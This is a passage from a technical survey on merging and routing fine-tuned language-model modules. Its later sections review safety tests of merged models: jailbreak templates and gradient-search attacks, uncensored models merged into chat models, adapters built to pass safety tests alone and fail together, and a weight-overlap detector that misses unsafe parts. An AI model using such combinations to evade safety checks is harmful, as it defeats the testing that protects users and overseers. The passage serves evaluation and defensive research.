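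The faster loss does not seem to depend on an interaction between the parts, because Zhou and Rodolà found the same tendency when they scaled down a misaligned adapter on its own. It may be that medical questions push the model well past the threshold for giving bad advice, while general questions push it only slightly past, so weakening the adapter makes the general answers safe first. Zhou and Rodolà argue instead that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, because that behaviour survived better when they kept only a random subset of the weight changes. But removing changes at random also weakens the adapter unless the remaining changes are scaled up, as in DARE, so the threshold could explain that result too.

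The choice of merge rule affected both kinds of harm. With a partner share of 10% on Qwen, plain linear merging kept 85% of both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm, while TIES kept 48% and 66% respectively. The partner's original size mattered even more. In most of these tests, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner to match the size of the misaligned adapter. When they left the retrieval adapter at its original size, a 10% share removed both harms.

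These results all come from merging released LoRA adapters, so they may not carry over to merges of fully fine-tuned models. The misalignment tests used two model families, and the secret-word scores came from Qwen3-8B. The results do show a gap in a common kind of check, because someone who merges a suspect adapter with harmless ones and asks only general questions may find nothing wrong while the model still gives bad medical advice.

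## Experiments with modules chosen separately for each input

If a fixed merge weakens a specialist module, the module stays weak even on its own subject. A router can use the module at full strength for the questions that need it, but a list of the modules is then not enough to predict which combination will process a given question.

### How a router chooses

In the most common routed design, the mixture of experts, a layer contains several alternative modules and a small router. For every word piece, the layer goes through four steps:

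1. The router scores each module. It usually multiplies the word piece's activation, the list of numbers $x$, by a second list $r_i$ that belongs to module $i$, so the score is $s_i = r_i \cdot x$.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula $w_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$.
3. It keeps the few modules with the highest weights. (Some routers select the modules first and calculate the weights afterwards.)
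4. The layer runs those modules and adds their outputs in proportion to the weights.

The next layer applies the same steps, with its own router, to the activation that the previous layer changed. An early choice of module can therefore alter all the later choices.

Developers normally train the router and the modules together, which requires access to the data for every module. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to add a router to LoRA adapters that are already trained. One method trains a classifier to predict which training task the whole question resembles, then uses a single mixture of adapters throughout. Another averages the activations that each adapter's training data produces and compares new activations with those averages.

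Their own method, Arrow, needs neither training nor data. An adapter changes an activation $h$ by adding a multiple of $B_iA_ih$. Arrow looks for the direction to which the adapter responds most strongly,

$$v_i = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|B_iA_iv\|,\qquad s_i = |v_i \cdot h|$$

and scores the adapter by how closely the activation lines up with that direction. For an adapter of rank 1, $v_i$ is simply the row $A_i$ scaled to length 1. The absolute value is there because $v_i$ and $-v_i$ produce equally strong responses. As a result, two opposite activations get the same score, although the adapter changes them in opposite ways. Arrow also uses only one direction per adapter and layer, while the rank-4 adapters in these experiments can respond to four.

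Arrow then averages the thin matrices with the chosen weights and multiplies the averages, which brings in the same cross products as factor-by-factor merging.

### How a change of wording changes the answer

Suppose a layer has a medical module and a legal module, and the question is whether a nurse can give a certain injection. Each module scores three possible answers, and only the router's scores for the modules depend on how the question is worded. For "Can a nurse give this jab?" the router gives the medical module 2.0 and the legal module 0. For "Can a registered nurse administer this injection?" it gives the medical module 1.0 and the legal module 1.2.

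| | Medical module alone | Legal module alone | Routed, first wording | Routed, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (medical, legal) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| "Yes" | 3.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 | 1.35 |
| "No" | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.36 | 1.65 |
| "It depends" | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Answer | Yes | No | Yes | It depends |

The second wording produces an answer that neither module gives alone. This happens whenever the medical module's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, meaning the two router scores differ by less than about 0.69. A fixed half-and-half mixture would answer "It depends" to both wordings. A router that kept only the higher-scoring module would never give that answer here.

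### How many paths there are

With eight modules and one choice at each of 32 layers, a word piece can take

$$8^{32} = 2^{96} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{28}$$

different paths. Real routers often keep several modules at once. The system that Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) describe in *FlexOlmo* has 32 layers and keeps four of eight modules at each. There are 70 ways to choose four modules out of eight, so the number of paths is $70^{32}$, or about $10^{59}$, even before the weights are taken into account. *GenKnowSub* (2025) uses Arrow to pick three of ten adapters for every word piece at every layer, which allows 120 sets per layer. Each word piece takes its own path, so a long answer can easily pass through combinations that nobody has tested.

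A system may have fewer distinct behaviours than possible paths, because many paths probably give nearly the same output and a router may never use most of them. Designers can also restrict which paths the router can choose. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents MERGE, a method that splits fine-tuned models into components, such as attention blocks, and searches for components that can share merged weights. MERGE then fixes one chain of components for each task. A small router predicts the task from the input and selects that task's chain, so a system for eight tasks has at most eight paths. The search scores these chains on validation data, so every path has had some testing before deployment.

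This restriction seems to leave little room for new abilities. On eight image tasks, the best version of MERGE averaged 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for eight separate models and 80.1% for the best static merge. It took up only about 1.7 times the space of the base model. In four other groups of tasks, it came within two points of the separate models' average but never passed it. MERGE recovers the accuracy that static merging loses, but its averages give no sign of new abilities.

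Qiu and colleagues also combined five of the image models and tested the result on traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures, none of which the five had been trained for. MERGE averaged 54.5% and the best static merge averaged 53.2%. The base model averages 41.8% on these tasks, based on its scores elsewhere in the paper. But one of the five models had learned to read house numbers, so it may recognise handwritten digits well by itself. The comparison omits the five models' individual scores, so the gain could be ordinary transfer from one of them.

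### Arrow on unfamiliar tasks

Ostapenko and colleagues trained 256 adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, each on a different language task. They evaluated the combined systems on ten other tests of common sense, question answering, programming and reasoning.

| System on Phi-2 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8 |
| One adapter trained jointly on all the tasks | 65.5 |
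| 256 adapters, uniform average | 64.8 |
| 256 adapters, Arrow | 66.6 |
| 10 adapters, uniform average | 67.1 |
| 10 adapters, Arrow | 67.4 |

Each of the ten adapters in the last two rows was trained on a group of similar tasks. Choosing adapters for each input clearly beat averaging them all when there were 256, but hardly mattered when there were ten. On the larger Mistral 7B model, Arrow scored 0.7 points below the ten averaged adapters. How the developers divided the tasks among the adapters made more difference than how the system selected adapters.

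Arrow with 256 adapters also beat joint training, but the table doesn't include the best single adapter's score on each test. One of the 256 might match or beat the routed system on any given test, so this is weaker evidence of new behaviour than the experiment in which Arrow combined a fact about a marriage, stored in one adapter, with a fact about a home, stored in another.

### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Shi and colleagues started with a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion word pieces of web text. They then simulated seven data owners, whose collections were news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. For each collection, they copied the public model's feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes every word piece separately),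 froze the originals, and trained only the copies on 50 billion word pieces.

During this training, the frozen public module ran beside the new one, and a router learned to choose between the two. Each new module was therefore trained to work with the public module, but not with other owners' modules. To build the full system, the researchers stacked the seven learned lists $r_i$ and the public one into a single router. They also lowered each owner's score slightly, so that the router chooses a specialist only when it scores clearly higher than the public module. An optional last step adjusts the router on public text.

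The table compares FlexOlmo with the best single model for each group of tests. The candidates are the public model and seven specialists.

| Group of tests | Best single model | FlexOlmo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 56.5 (educational text) | 60.4 | +3.9 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 27.0 (educational text) | 30.9 | +3.9 |
| Admission exams | 42.0 (mathematics) | 45.1 | +3.1 |
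| Writing news | 77.7 (news) | 80.7 | +3.0 |
| Scientific literature | 52.0 (academic) | 54.3 | +2.3 |
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 (public) | 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 58.8 (public) | 59.8 | +1.0 |
| Mixed reasoning | 45.6 (mathematics) | 46.4 | +0.8 |
| Programming | 21.0 (code) | 17.2 | −3.8 |
| Mathematics | 53.1 (mathematics) | 48.5 | −4.6 |
| Writing poems | 67.5 (creative writing) | 62.2 | −5.3 |
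| Average | 51.8 | 52.4 | +0.6 |

FlexOlmo beat every single model on eight of the eleven groups. Shi and colleagues write that it matches or surpasses the specialists on the other three as well, but their own scores contradict this. A simple switch that sent each group of tests to its best single model would average 51.8, so most of FlexOlmo's overall advantage comes from having the right specialist available. Without the optional router training it averaged 51.3, slightly below that imaginary switch. (The paper's headline is a 41% relative gain over the public model, whereas the published averages of 42.4 and 52.4 give 24%.)

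The most interesting gains are on the multiple-choice tests and the tests with written answers, where the combination did better than the public model even though every specialist did worse. These gains suggest a new ability, but there are more ordinary explanations. Each group contains several tests, and different models may be best at different ones. FlexOlmo also uses 20 billion parameters for each word piece, compared with 7 billion for a single model, and combining models often evens out their individual errors. In a smaller experiment with four models, a plain average of the weights scored 70.6 on the multiple-choice tests, almost the same as FlexOlmo's 71.0, so that gain does not depend on choosing modules separately for each input.

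Routing had its clearest advantage over static merging in mathematics, where the plain average of the four models scored 17.5 and FlexOlmo scored 50.7, about the same as the mathematics model alone. That difference accounts for half of FlexOlmo's total lead over the static merge. An ordinary mixture of experts, trained jointly on all the data with twice the training compute, averaged 51.5, compared with 47.8 for FlexOlmo.

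The single models also seem to be separately trained networks rather than the modules inside FlexOlmo. A stricter comparison would pair each module with only the public module, then check which questions the full system solves that none of these pairs can. Without that check, the scores are much better evidence of convenience and breadth than of new behaviour.

### A model that composes modules

*SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the router with a language model, the composer, that writes a new module. The modules are prefixes, trained numbers that a model reads as if they were text placed before the prompt. The composer, based on Gemma 3 4B, receives two prefixes, with written descriptions and examples of the tasks they were trained for. It also receives examples of a new task and an explanation of how the earlier tasks relate to it. It then produces a prefix for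 the new task. The composer runs once per task, whereas FlexOlmo's router runs once per word piece.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent tasks that each combine two existing ones. One asks how many "for" loops a piece of C++ code contains and whether someone has correctly explained what a pronoun refers to. They trained the composer on about 17,000 of these tasks and tested it on 15 others. For five of the 15, neither of their source tasks had been used in training.

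On all 15 tasks, the composed prefix had a lower prediction error than the average of the two source prefixes or any of the other weight merges. It also ranked first on the five tasks with unfamiliar sources. However, putting worked examples of the new task in the prompt gave a lower error than the composed prefix on 11 of the 15. After further training on the new task, the composed prefix had the lowest error on 13, but by then the system had learned from that task directly.

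It is doubtful how much of this success comes from the modules. When Dery and colleagues withheld the prefixes and gave the composer only text, its rating on the Elo scale (the one chess players use) fell from 1,714 to 1,622. A gap of 92 points means that the full version would win on about 63% of tasks, or nine or ten out of 15. With only the prefixes, the rating was 1,455. They also tried choosing the source tasks from random pairs, with Gemini picking the most relevant pair. After further training, the average error was 0.62 for a prefix trained from scratch, 0.50 with these loosely related sources and 0.45 with the true ones. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore survived without the right sources. (The average is crude, since the size of the error varies a lot between tasks.)

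### Three sources of change

A routed system can behave differently from its parts because of what the modules contain or which modules the router picks, or because a module receives activations unlike those it received in training. For example, a mathematics module in layer 20 may receive an activation that a code module changed in layer 19.

The router's influence is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can keep the modules and change only the selection. Shi and colleagues did this with a system in which a classifier sends each question to one of four whole models. The system scored 21.5 in mathematics with one language model as the classifier and 41.5 with another. The four models were identical in both runs, so the 20-point difference came entirely from the classifier's choices. FlexOlmo offers a similar comparison for a router inside the layers. Optional training of the router,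 with the modules unchanged, raised the score on tests with written answers from 53.2 to 59.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5. Ostapenko and colleagues compared Arrow with a perfect selector that always used the adapter trained for the task. Arrow nearly matched it on the 256 training tasks, so poor selection lowered Arrow's scores only slightly there.

Removing or replacing a module can test the effect of its content. When Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news module, the model got worse at writing news and its other scores hardly changed. This suggests that the module's content matters mainly for its own subject. But removing the module also changes the routing, because other modules then handle the word pieces that the news module would have received. A cleaner test would keep every routing choice the same and replace only the news module's weights with those of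 the public module.

Unfamiliar activations are much harder to study. The closest evidence comes from a version of FlexOlmo whose modules were trained without the frozen public module beside them. It averaged 38.8 in the four-model experiment, compared with 46.7 for the version with coordinated training, and scored 19.3 rather than 51.5 in mathematics. A separately trained mathematics model scored 50.4, so the skill was probably still present and the failure came from how the system combined the modules. The drop could have occurred because the modules had diverged too far to use one another's activations, as Shi and colleagues believe, or because separate training did not train the router to choose between a specialist and the public module.

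To test whether unfamiliar activations cause a module to contribute poorly, researchers would need a log of the modules chosen for each word piece. They could then replay an answer with the same choices and weights, but give one module the activation it would have received if only the public module had run in the earlier layers. If the module's contribution recovered, the unfamiliar activation was the cause. If it stayed poor, the more likely cause would be the module itself or the router's decision to use it. None of the experiments on FlexOlmo, MERGE, Arrow or SkillSmith includes this comparison, so how often unfamiliar activations cause new behaviour is still unknown.

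## Safety tests of merged models

Chat models refuse harmful requests because developers trained them to, and merging can weaken this training like any other. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged misaligned models with aligned ones and found that the misalignment could spread to the merged model. They measured safety by having a classifier judge the answers to fixed prompts. To address the problem, they tuned each merge on synthetic safety data.

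If the base model or one of the parts already shows the same safety failure, the merged model inherited it, and testing the parts separately would have revealed it. If none of them shows it, the merge created the failure. Passing scores for the parts would then not reveal the risk, although the refusal margins in the earlier threshold example might.

Hammoud and colleagues' result concerns failures that a merged model inherits from its components. But Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, cite it as evidence that individually safe models can merge into a misaligned one, which would be much more worrying. Ding (2026) reports in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters can be built to pass safety tests alone and fail them together. Components can therefore be designed to create new failures when combined, but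 this result doesn't show how often such failures arise by accident.

### 120 merges under fixed prompts

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled test, SkillSafe-Bench, in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They merged each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) with a mathematics adapter and, separately, with a public "uncensored" version of the same model, whose refusals had been removed. They used four merging rules and five merge coefficients, which gave 120 merged models. They gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model complied with.

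Two classifiers scored every answer, and an answer counted as harmful only if both flagged it. On 100 answers that Ma and colleagues labelled by hand, this rule matched their labels 84% of the time. Adding the second classifier made the scoring more cautious but not more accurate, since the HarmBench classifier alone agreed better with the hand labels. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.78, against 0.66 for the pair.

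The table gives the attack success rates for task arithmetic.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.5% | 17.0% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, coefficient 0.2 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics, coefficient 0.6 | 10.0% | 7.7% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics, coefficient 1.0 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 65.2% |
| Uncensored, coefficient 0.2 | 26.8% | 18.2% | 50.7% |
| Uncensored, coefficient 0.6 | 46.0% | 30.7% | 59.0% |
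| Uncensored, coefficient 1.0 | 60.3% | 53.0% | 65.2% |

The mathematics adapter's apparent safety benefit on Qwen and Llama was largely a scoring artefact. The two judges flagged 21% of the answers to HarmBench requests for copyrighted text, while HarmBench's own check, which looks for verbatim copying, flagged none. The merges with mathematics probably gave fewer answers that the judges wrongly counted as harmful. On Mistral, which complied with almost half of the requests to begin with, the mathematics adapter reduced safety as much as the uncensored model did.

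Each of these merges adds only one task vector to the base model, so they cannot show how parts interact. At a coefficient of 1.0, task arithmetic reproduces the fine-tuned model. The grid can still show whether adding a task vector at reduced strength gives a model worse than both the base model and the fine-tuned model. None of the 120 models was worse than both by more than about 1.5 points. Mistral's rise from 48% to 65% therefore came from fine-tuning on mathematics, and merging preserved it.

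Ma and colleagues also point out that the four merging rules gave results within 3.5 points of each other, and conclude that the effect comes from the task vector, not the rule. But with only one task vector, the rules differ little, because a weighted sum and a weighted average are then the same formula and TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve.

### Similar scores, different resistance to attack

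A fixed prompt tests a model only once, but a real attacker who is refused will try again. Ma and colleagues expected repeated attempts to matter because earlier research had traced refusal mainly to the first few word pieces of an answer. An attack that gets past those may meet little further resistance.

The researchers tried several types of attack on 50 of the 400 requests. One was a gradient search, which uses the model's derivatives to look for a prompt that makes compliance more likely. In another, they ran six public jailbreak templates and kept the least refusing answer. The table shows attack success rates before and after merging with a mathematics adapter at a coefficient of 0.6. It includes three more base models, added to check the result.

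| Base model | Fixed prompts | Jailbreak templates | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 10% | 76% → 70% | 48% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% → 14% | 54% → 70% | 20% → 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% → 2% | 64% → 60% | 0% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% → 8% | unmerged rate missing; 22–24% after | 22% → 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% → 14% | 16% → 14% | 28% → 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% → 65% | not tested | 50% → 54% |

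The merges of Phi-4-mini and the larger Qwen both had a rate of 14% under fixed prompts. With the templates, Phi-4-mini stayed at 14% and Qwen rose to 70%. The Gemma merge had the lowest rate of all under fixed prompts, but the templates succeeded on 60% of the requests. A low rate under fixed prompts is therefore poor evidence that a merged model will resist an attack.

Most of this fragility came from the base models, not from merging. Before merging, the templates succeeded on 64% of requests to Gemma and 76% of requests to the smaller Qwen, and both rates were slightly lower afterwards. Ma and colleagues found little support for their suspicion that merging might damage the deeper part of a model's safety training while leaving its ordinary refusals intact, and they accept that merged models often inherit their weakness from the base.

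The larger Qwen is the one possible exception. After merging, the templates succeeded on 8 more of the 50 requests, although the gradient search succeeded on 5 fewer. The success rate of the fixed prompts also rose, from 8% to 14% on 400 requests. That rise is about 2.7 standard errors if the two results are independent, so it is probably real. It is evidence against the view that a well-aligned base model can safely absorb a harmless skill. However, the merged model may have inherited the failure from the mathematics part, which the comparison did not include at full strength.

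The two attacks also rank the models' robustness differently. The gradient search succeeded on only 4% of requests to the Gemma merge, while the templates succeeded on 60%. Against the Phi-4-mini merge, the gradient search succeeded more often than the templates, and more often than it did against the merge of the smaller Qwen. For this reason, Ma and colleagues rank models from different families by the templates alone. They have better evidence for the difference between the smaller Qwen and Llama. A gradient search five times as long succeeded on 40% of requests to the Qwen merge and 12% to the Llama merge, and an attack written by another language model succeeded on 16% and 8%, respectively.

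With 50 requests, a measured rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 42%. But the tests are paired, because each model received the same requests in both conditions. On the smaller Qwen's merge, the gradient search turned eight refusals into harmful answers and no harmful answers into refusals, a result that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The templates are not really adaptive because their wording is fixed. On the smaller Qwen's merge, one template alone succeeded on 74% of the requests, slightly more than the 70% for the set of six, because the rule for picking the least refusing answer sometimes picked badly. Testers could therefore find much of this weakness by phrasing each harmful request in several ways, without searching for more effective wordings.

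### Overlap with a safety subspace

If most failures are inherited, a cheap way to recognise a dangerous part before merging would prevent many of them. Ma and colleagues tried to do this from the weights alone. They subtracted the weights of a copy with its refusals removed from those of the base model, and found the few directions in each weight matrix that account for most of the difference. These directions span what they call the safety subspace, $S$. The warning sign is the share of a task vector's squared length that lies inside it:

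$$\text{overlap}(\tau) = \frac{\|P_S\,\tau\|^2}{\|\tau\|^2}$$

Here $P_S\tau$ is the part of the task vector inside the subspace. An overlap of 1 means the whole vector is inside, and 0 means none of it is.

The uncensored model had an overlap of 0.99, while adapters for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had about 0.001. This separation is less impressive than it looks, because the subspace came from the same method of removing refusals that produced the uncensored model, so a high overlap was almost guaranteed. The adapters' overlap is roughly what a random vector would have, since the subspace has at most eight directions out of several thousand.

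A survey of six public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B showed the limits of the overlap measure. Five of the six complied with 42–68% of the harmful requests on their own, and their overlaps were 0.99, 0.32, 0.29, 0.002 and 0.001. Judged by overlap, the last two would have been classed as ordinary skills. When Ma and colleagues merged the model with an overlap of 0.001 into Qwen, the attack success rate under fixed prompts rose from 20% to 47%. An adapter trained on ordinary instructions, with an overlap of 0.034, raised it from 20% to 28%.

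A high overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust a part, but a low overlap is not evidence that the part is safe. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sending the part a list of harmful requests is a more sensitive test. That test would have exposed all five of these models. The overlap also describes only one task vector at a time. Even perpendicular task vectors can interact, so the overlap cannot rule out a failure that two parts create together.

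### When refusal crowded out classification

SkillSafe-Bench combines a safe base model with one new part. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, instead merged two parts that were both meant to improve safety. They fine-tuned all the weights of two copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. One copy, the classifier, learned from about 9,000 examples to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. The other, the refuser, learned from about 262,000 examples to turn down jailbreak attempts.

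The researchers merged the refuser and the classifier in equal shares using four merging rules. They later repeated the experiment with a refuser trained on only 9,000 examples, the same number as the classifier.

| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered | Harm level correct, matched data | Attacks refused, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% | same model | same model |
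| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% | same model | same model |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

The original merges classified at most 12.9% of the prompts correctly, compared with 77.0% for the classifier. Testing only refusals would have missed this failure, because the merges refused 81–85% of the attacks, nearly as many as the refuser.

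Strictly, this is a lost ability rather than new behaviour, because the base model and the refuser cannot do the classification task either. The scores may also overstate how much the model forgot about harm. If the four levels were equally common, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models that score far below this probably often fail to name a level, perhaps because they refuse the prompt, but they may still recognise the level internally.

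The interaction for refusals under linear averaging is 81.1 − 0.8 − 88.0 + 28.7 = +21.0 points. This is a large superadditive result, but the refuser alone scored higher (88.0) than the merged model (81.1). The interaction is positive because the classifier, which almost never refuses (0.8), lowered the merged model's refusal rate much less than its own score would predict.

### Unequal task vectors

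The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel each other. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the problem to their difference in length. In every layer, the refuser's task vector was four to five times as long as the classifier's (0.84–1.41 compared with 0.20–0.35). The refuser was trained on about 29 times as many examples, which probably explains much of the difference.

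Size clearly matters under TIES, because the larger change wins whenever two parts push a weight in opposite directions. The refuser won 73.5% of such conflicts. (The trimming step should not favour it, since TIES trims each task vector separately.)

The explanation is less convincing for linear averaging, which keeps half of each of the classifier's changes, however large the refuser's changes are. This holds even though the classifier supplies only about 4–6% of the merged change's squared length when the vectors are perpendicular and their length ratio is four or five. The refuser's changes may interfere with the classifier's inside the network, or the classifier may need more than half its strength. Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical adapter with a harmless one, and this second effect, dilution, almost eliminated the medical adapter's broad misalignment. Choudhary and colleagues did not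 test the classifier's task vector alone at half strength, which would separate the two explanations.

The rerun with matched data was inconclusive. With fewer training examples, 0.002% of the refuser's weights moved by more than 0.002, down from 0.10%. If the size of the refuser's weight changes had been the main problem under linear averaging, classification should have improved, but it fell from 12.7% to 10.5%. TIES also did no better than before.

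Only the combination of DARE and TIES changed as the size explanation predicts. Classification rose to 20.0%, while refusals fell to 29.2%, about the same as the base model. Choudhary and colleagues take this as causal support for the role of size, but the support is weak because another random seed for DARE might give a different balance. The retrained refuser was also less effective by itself, refusing 77.0% of attacks instead of 88.0%. Choudhary and colleagues note that a cleaner test, which they leave to future work, would rescale the full-data task vectors to equal length before merging.

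Merging a large update with a small one is still likely to cause problems. Comparing the lengths of the task vectors takes almost no compute and reveals such a difference in size. The classifier's collapse shows that a cosine near zero does not guarantee that the merged model will keep both abilities.

### Attention heads that neither part needed

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for changes in how the merged model works. They studied its attention heads, the parts of a layer that control how much it draws on each earlier word. Gemma 3 1B has 104 of them. For each model, they used an evolutionary search to switch off as many heads as possible without changing performance by more than three percentage points. They switched off a head by replacing its output with an average.

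The classifier needed 76 heads and the refuser needed 63, and 46 heads were common to both. Neither model needed the remaining 11. The models merged by linear averaging and by DARE combined with TIES each needed 8 of those 11, while the SLERP model needed 5 and the model merged by TIES alone needed 4. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that averaging weights reorganises the network's computation and creates dependencies that neither original model had.

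These numbers are close to chance, though such dependencies would be striking because nobody could predict them by studying the parts. The linear average needed 64 heads, and a random choice of 64 heads out of 104 would include 6.8 of those 11 on average. For the other three merges, the expected numbers are between 5.7 and 7.0. Choudhary and colleagues also point out that the search has more than one good solution, but they give only one set of heads per model. Repeating the search several times on the same unmerged model would show how much the sets vary without merging.

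A different pattern is less likely to be due to chance. The linear average still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refuser had needed, but only 13 of the 30 that only the classifier had needed. This fits the test scores, in which refusal survived and classification did not, but does not fully explain them. SLERP kept two-thirds of the classifier's own heads and performed no better, so a head that survives merging may no longer do its old job.

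### Hazardous knowledge and toxic text

Apart from any effect on refusals, a merge could make a model more dangerous by giving it more usable knowledge of dangerous subjects. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested this while looking for models whose confidence better matches their accuracy. They merged a raw pre-trained model with its chat version, raising the coefficient in steps of 0.1 from 0 (the pre-trained model) to 1 (the chat version). They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which a lower score is safer. They also used ToxiGen, a test about toxic language on which a higher score is safer.

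| Coefficient | 0 (raw model) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 (chat model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, hazardous knowledge | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hazardous knowledge | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, toxicity safety | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity safety | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

Merging barely changed hazardous knowledge. All nine Gemma merges scored higher than both of their source models, but by at most 2.4 points. General knowledge also rose, with the best Gemma merge scoring 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 42.4% for the raw model and 39.8% for the chat model. The small rise in hazardous knowledge is probably part of a general improvement in answering exam questions rather than a release of hidden expertise.

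This is reassuring about the merged model's knowledge, but WMDP does not test refusals. A merged model that knows no more than before can still be more dangerous if it refuses less often.

The toxicity scores were much less stable. Mixing 10% of the raw model into the chat model removed about two-thirds of the chat model's advantage over the raw model for Gemma, and all of it for Qwen. Here the merge weakens the part that contains the safety training, whereas in SkillSafe-Bench the safety training was in the base model. Weakening a part can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on where the safety training is.

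Hu and colleagues argue that any merge between a raw model and its chat version must be at least as safe as the raw model. Their results contradict this, since all nine Qwen merges scored lower on toxicity, meaning less safe, than the raw Qwen. The differences are at most 2.5 points and could be noise, but the principle is still wrong because a merged model's score can fall outside the range between the scores of the two models it combines. The hazardous-knowledge scores in the same experiment show this.

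It is also unclear what the toxicity scores measure. The raw Gemma and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which is unlikely if the test scored text that each model wrote. The models probably had to answer yes or no to whether statements were hateful, and these four probably gave the same answer every time. If so, the scores measure how well a model recognises toxic text, not how often it produces it.

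### Merging methods that try to preserve alignment

The simplest remedy is to move a fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back towards those of the aligned model it came from. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that this improves performance on the new task with less loss of safety. The method needs no additional safety data. It is equivalent to scaling the task vector by a coefficient below 1, so how much it helps depends on the base model. In SkillSafe-Bench, a coefficient of 0.2 made Mistral only slightly less safe, but 0.4 raised its attack success rate from 48% to 62%.

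Another approach adds safety training as a separate component. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues describe MergeAlign, which interpolates between the task vectors of a specialist model and an aligned model. It made Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance substantially safer, with little or no loss of skill. According to Ma and colleagues, both of these works measured safety with fixed prompts, so neither shows whether the merged models would resist an attack.

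Roy and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, AlignMerge. If $\theta_0$ is an aligned chat model and $\delta$ is the total change that the merge makes to its weights, AlignMerge looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\|\delta - \tau_k\|_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}}\|P_A\delta\|_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max\{0,\; A_{\min} - A(\theta_0+\delta)\}\big]^2$$

The sum pulls the merged model towards its parts, using a distance $G$ that gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the model's output. For any $G$, the sum alone is smallest at the ordinary weighted average of the task vectors. The middle term penalises changes in the directions that matter most for answers to safety prompts. If the pull in one such direction has weight 1 and the penalty has weight 4, the merge keeps a fifth of the averaged change there. The last term applies only when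 an alignment score $A$ falls below a chosen minimum. The score measures how clearly the model's internal states separate safe from unsafe answers.

On Llama 3 8B, AlignMerge produced toxic output in 8.3% of cases, compared with 22.7% for plain averaging. The merged components were a safety-trained model with a rate of 6.1% and two task specialists with rates of 25.8% and 24.1%. Plain averaging therefore did not create a new failure, since both specialists had higher rates than the averaged model. Roy and colleagues claim that AlignMerge matches or exceeds the best specialist in usefulness, but it scored 0.7 to 1.1 points lower than the stronger specialist on all three measures.

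Some of AlignMerge's advantage is built into the comparison, because the alignment score it optimises is also one of the measures used to judge it. The toxicity rates and the ratings by a language model are more independent evidence. The effect of the last term is hard to explain. The minimum alignment score is by definition no higher than the chat model's own score of 0.62, and the merge scored 0.71 without the term, so the term should have made no difference. Yet removing it raised the toxicity rate from 8.3% to 13.9%. The comparison with MergeAlign is also doubtful, because Roy and colleagues attribute that method to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning on synthetic safety data.

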